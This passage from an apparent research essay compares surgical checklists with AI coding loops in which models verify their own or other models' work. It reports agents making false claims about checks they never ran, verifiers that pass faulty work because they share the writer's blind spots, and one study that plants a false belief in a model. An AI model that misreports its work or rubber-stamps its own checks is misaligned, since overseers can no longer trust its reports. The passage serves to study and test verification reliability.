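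| Nobody can test the item at the time of the mark | C&C nurses ticked the debrief before the first incision | RePro never runs the code, and Shen and colleagues' system couldn't complete the experiments for 23 of 96 repositories | Holds, although the obstacle in AI is access, not timing |
| The marker shares the doer's assumptions | Nurses deferred to surgeons, but the studies didn't measure shared mistakes | Zhuang and colleagues used one model to write and check code, and its fidelity to the proposal barely improved | Untested in surgery; well supported in AI |

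In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work through a command line. The team took the first complete solution in each log, rebuilt it in a fresh environment and graded it with the official tests. After reaching that solution, the agents checked it in 99.53 per cent of cases, but they caught only 61.43 per cent of the wrong solutions.

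Their checks passed about 90 per cent of the right solutions and 38 per cent of the wrong ones, so a pass was about 2.4 times as likely when the solution was right. A pass was therefore far more informative than a tick for introductions in Copenhagen, where the ratio was 1.05. But only 51.52 per cent of the solutions that passed were right, because most first solutions were wrong.

Cuadron and Gupta found a ratio of only 1.04 for test runs that passed before an agent submitted its work. They used different tasks and models from Luo and colleagues, and they also measured later. Luo and colleagues judged each solution before the agent had acted on its check, and accuracy then rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points. Once an agent has repaired the faults its tests can detect, most of the remaining faults are ones the tests miss, so another pass adds little.

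The same thing happens in the earlier example of a verifier that always misses the same eight faults. On the first reading it passes eight of the 40 unmet criteria, or 20 per cent. At the end it passes all eight that are still unmet. The code is much better, but the final marks no longer distinguish met criteria from unmet ones.

A check can still pass without testing anything. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a loop that uses three formal verification tools, which test mathematical statements about a program. The loop's original templates produced some statements that were just "true", so the tools passed them without proving anything. The loop now includes an audit for such statements, because without one its first round would have counted as a success.

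There is no sign that automated verifiers generally err towards passing work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a benchmark's verifiers, of which 24 caused good work to fail and only two let bad work pass. One of those two came from a rule that required success on 90 per cent of 13 designs. Twelve successes earned full marks, so a circuit description with a proven error passed.

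The imbalance may be partly due to how the defects were found. One method, running a reference program through the verifier, is better at exposing wrong fails than wrong passes. Still, these verifiers' errors look quite different from those on the form at C&C, where almost every error would have been a false "yes".

### Mistakes that the writer and verifier share

Shared assumptions are a risk in AI loops regardless of what happened in surgery. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) planted one by training a small model to read "at most 7" as "less than 7". Asked how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 7, 9 are at most 7, it would answer two instead of three. The model then wrote tasks and programs to solve them. The researchers ran the programs to get an answer key, and trained the model on those of its answers that matched the key.

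In the first round of one run, the key contained the misreading in all 431 tasks of this kind that the researchers could check. After three rounds of training, the model gave the right answer at most 3 per cent of the time on questions where the misreading mattered. When a copy of the model without the planted error wrote the programs for the key, the figure rose to between 23 and 58 per cent. The researchers say the first result is close to true by construction, because running a program can't reveal a misreading already written into it. For the same reason, a log showing that a program ran doesn't show that the assumptions behind it are correct.

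The better key also caused a new mistake, which the corrected model made increasingly often on lists that didn't contain the limit, where the old misreading had given the right answer. For instance, it might count the 9 in a list without a 7. Unlike RePro, a loop that retests only the failed criterion could easily miss such an error.

A verifier from another company may help. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge but not coding. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models.

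Lu and colleagues measured a verifier's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The benefit was largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families. One reason may be that strong models already check their own work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to catch. Qwen3 models checked their own work in 96 per cent of their outputs. The models tested are now old, and the result may not carry over to code.

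RePro partly avoids the problem because DeepSeek-V3 grades code that an OpenAI model wrote. But DeepSeek-V3 also extracts the criteria, so if it misinterprets a formula in the paper, it may write a wrong criterion and then fail correct code. *Autonomous Research Agents* uses the term "grader capture" for a related problem in benchmarks, where a rubric written by a language model has the same blind spots as the agent it grades. RePro's verifier is given the original paper, so it could catch the mistake, but its instructions are to judge the code, not the criterion.

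### Where surgery is a poor guide

A loop can copy the checklist's items but not the conversation around them, which may be what helps patients. *Reality check for checklists* (Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2009) makes a similar argument about the Keystone project in Michigan, which reduced catheter infections in 103 intensive care units by up to 66 per cent. It describes a broad effort to change the units' culture and organisation, with audit and feedback, although newspapers credited a simple checklist.

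Running Hospital's *Checklists ain't all* (2010) reproduces a passage arguing that safer care needs a simple summary of what to do, measurement and feedback on outcomes, and a better culture. An AI loop has the summary and can have the measurement, but it has no workplace culture to improve. In *Reality Check for Checklists*, Nichols quotes Bosk as saying that anything that gets people talking about how they work is probably good, and that checklists "could go either way". According to Kocman et al. (2018), Catchpole and Russ argued in 2015 that presenting checklists as a powerful solution to complex problems was an oversimplification and a distraction.

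Pronovost, who co-wrote the Keystone article with Bosk, emphasized memory more. Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study* reports that he said checklists improve recall, prompt people to do every step and make minimum expectations clear. Those benefits should carry over to code, since most of RePro's gain came from its detailed criteria.

The benefits of talking are less likely to carry over. When a surgical team shares its concerns, somebody can raise a problem that isn't on the list, whereas RePro's verifier has to stick to one criterion. Surgical teams don't always take that opportunity, though. Fridrich and colleagues found that in 39 per cent of cases, not everyone stopped work for the checklist.

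This difference also means that the average gap between recorded and observed compliance in Copenhagen probably overstates how often a loop would skip a check. The largest gaps there included introductions, which have no equivalent in a list of facts about code. A learning rate is more like a patient's identity, which every team confirmed. But factual items can get a superficial check too, as the Swiss observers saw.

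Rank and fear have no clear counterpart in RePro. Its verifier doesn't work for the editor and isn't reprimanded for issuing a fail. Training could make a model tend to approve work, but that hypothesis needs its own evidence. We can therefore learn little about improving a verifier from changes meant to protect nurses, such as removing the threat of discipline.

Agents also leave much better records than surgical teams, so a tool such as FaithDetector can catch most false claims without cameras. Early detection can save time and effort. Yang and colleagues found that when developers challenged a false claim themselves, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

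Rerunning a test is easy compared with repeating an operation, but rechecking can introduce new errors. *Vestrum* (2026) describes an auditor that re-examined finished answers on a test of agents' memory. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing five and breaking nine. Checking each note against its source as the agent wrote it worked much better, repairing 17 of the 18 notes examined during development.

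Repeating a test may also miss the same fault each time. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) recommends checking the result through a different code path from the one that produced it. For example, a program that saves a spreadsheet incorrectly may still hold the correct values in memory, so the agent has to open the saved file to see the error.

The gains Zhou and colleagues achieved with RePro are the strongest evidence against expecting mostly empty marks, since marks unrelated to the code could hardly have produced them. Surgery is a closer parallel for agents that report on their own work, because they can claim a check they never made. RePro's verifier is more likely to read the code and miss the fault than to skip the check.

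### Predictions that could fail

**A loop's pass rate will rise faster than an independent grade of the same criteria.** The gap between them widens if some edits satisfy the verifier without meeting the criterion. Missed faults alone wouldn't widen it. In the example with eight permanent misses, the number of criteria the loop passes and the number actually met both rise by 32.

To test this, researchers would save the code after every round and have an independent grader mark the same criteria. They should look separately at criteria that changed from fail to pass, because correcting a wrong fail raises the pass rate without improving the code. RePro's published scores and internal marks aren't enough for this test, because only about 60 per cent of its criteria match anything in the PaperBench rubrics. For criteria that require a run, the grader could follow *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which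 gives credit only for outputs it can regenerate by replaying the submission. The prediction fails if the two rates rise together.

**A verifier that only reads code will miss more of the faults that show up when the code runs than of those visible in a single line.** To test this, researchers could plant both kinds in working programs. A learning rate of 1e-5 would be visible in a single line, while mismatched data shapes would cause an obvious error in a short run. The researchers would compare how often the verifier passes each kind, then let the same verifier run the code. If it misses both kinds equally often, or if running the code doesn't help, being unable to test an item matters less than the comparison with pre-charting suggests.

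**A verifier will pass more faulty code from its own model than from other models.** Researchers could test this with the design that *Verification Mirage* (2026) used for questions about medical images. Six models judged every wrong answer that any of the six had produced, without knowing which model had written it. The analysis adjusted for each verifier's general leniency and for differences between the questions. Researchers could do the same with faulty implementations of a paper's criteria. If verifiers are no more likely to accept their own model's errors after those adjustments, using a different model as verifier has no special advantage.

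**An agent will pass more faulty work if a fail means that it has to do the repair.** Testing this would come closest to testing what happened at C&C, where an honest blank made more work for the nurse. The same model would mark the same code in two separate conversations. Its instructions would say in one that another agent will repair any failures, and in the other that it must repair them itself. Researchers would compare the marks with known faults and count both false passes and false fails, since a model could avoid false passes by failing everything. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims in their reports would encourage them to leave things out. If the instructions make no difference to the marks, the prospect of extra work doesn't affect that agent's marking as it affected the nurses' box-ticking.
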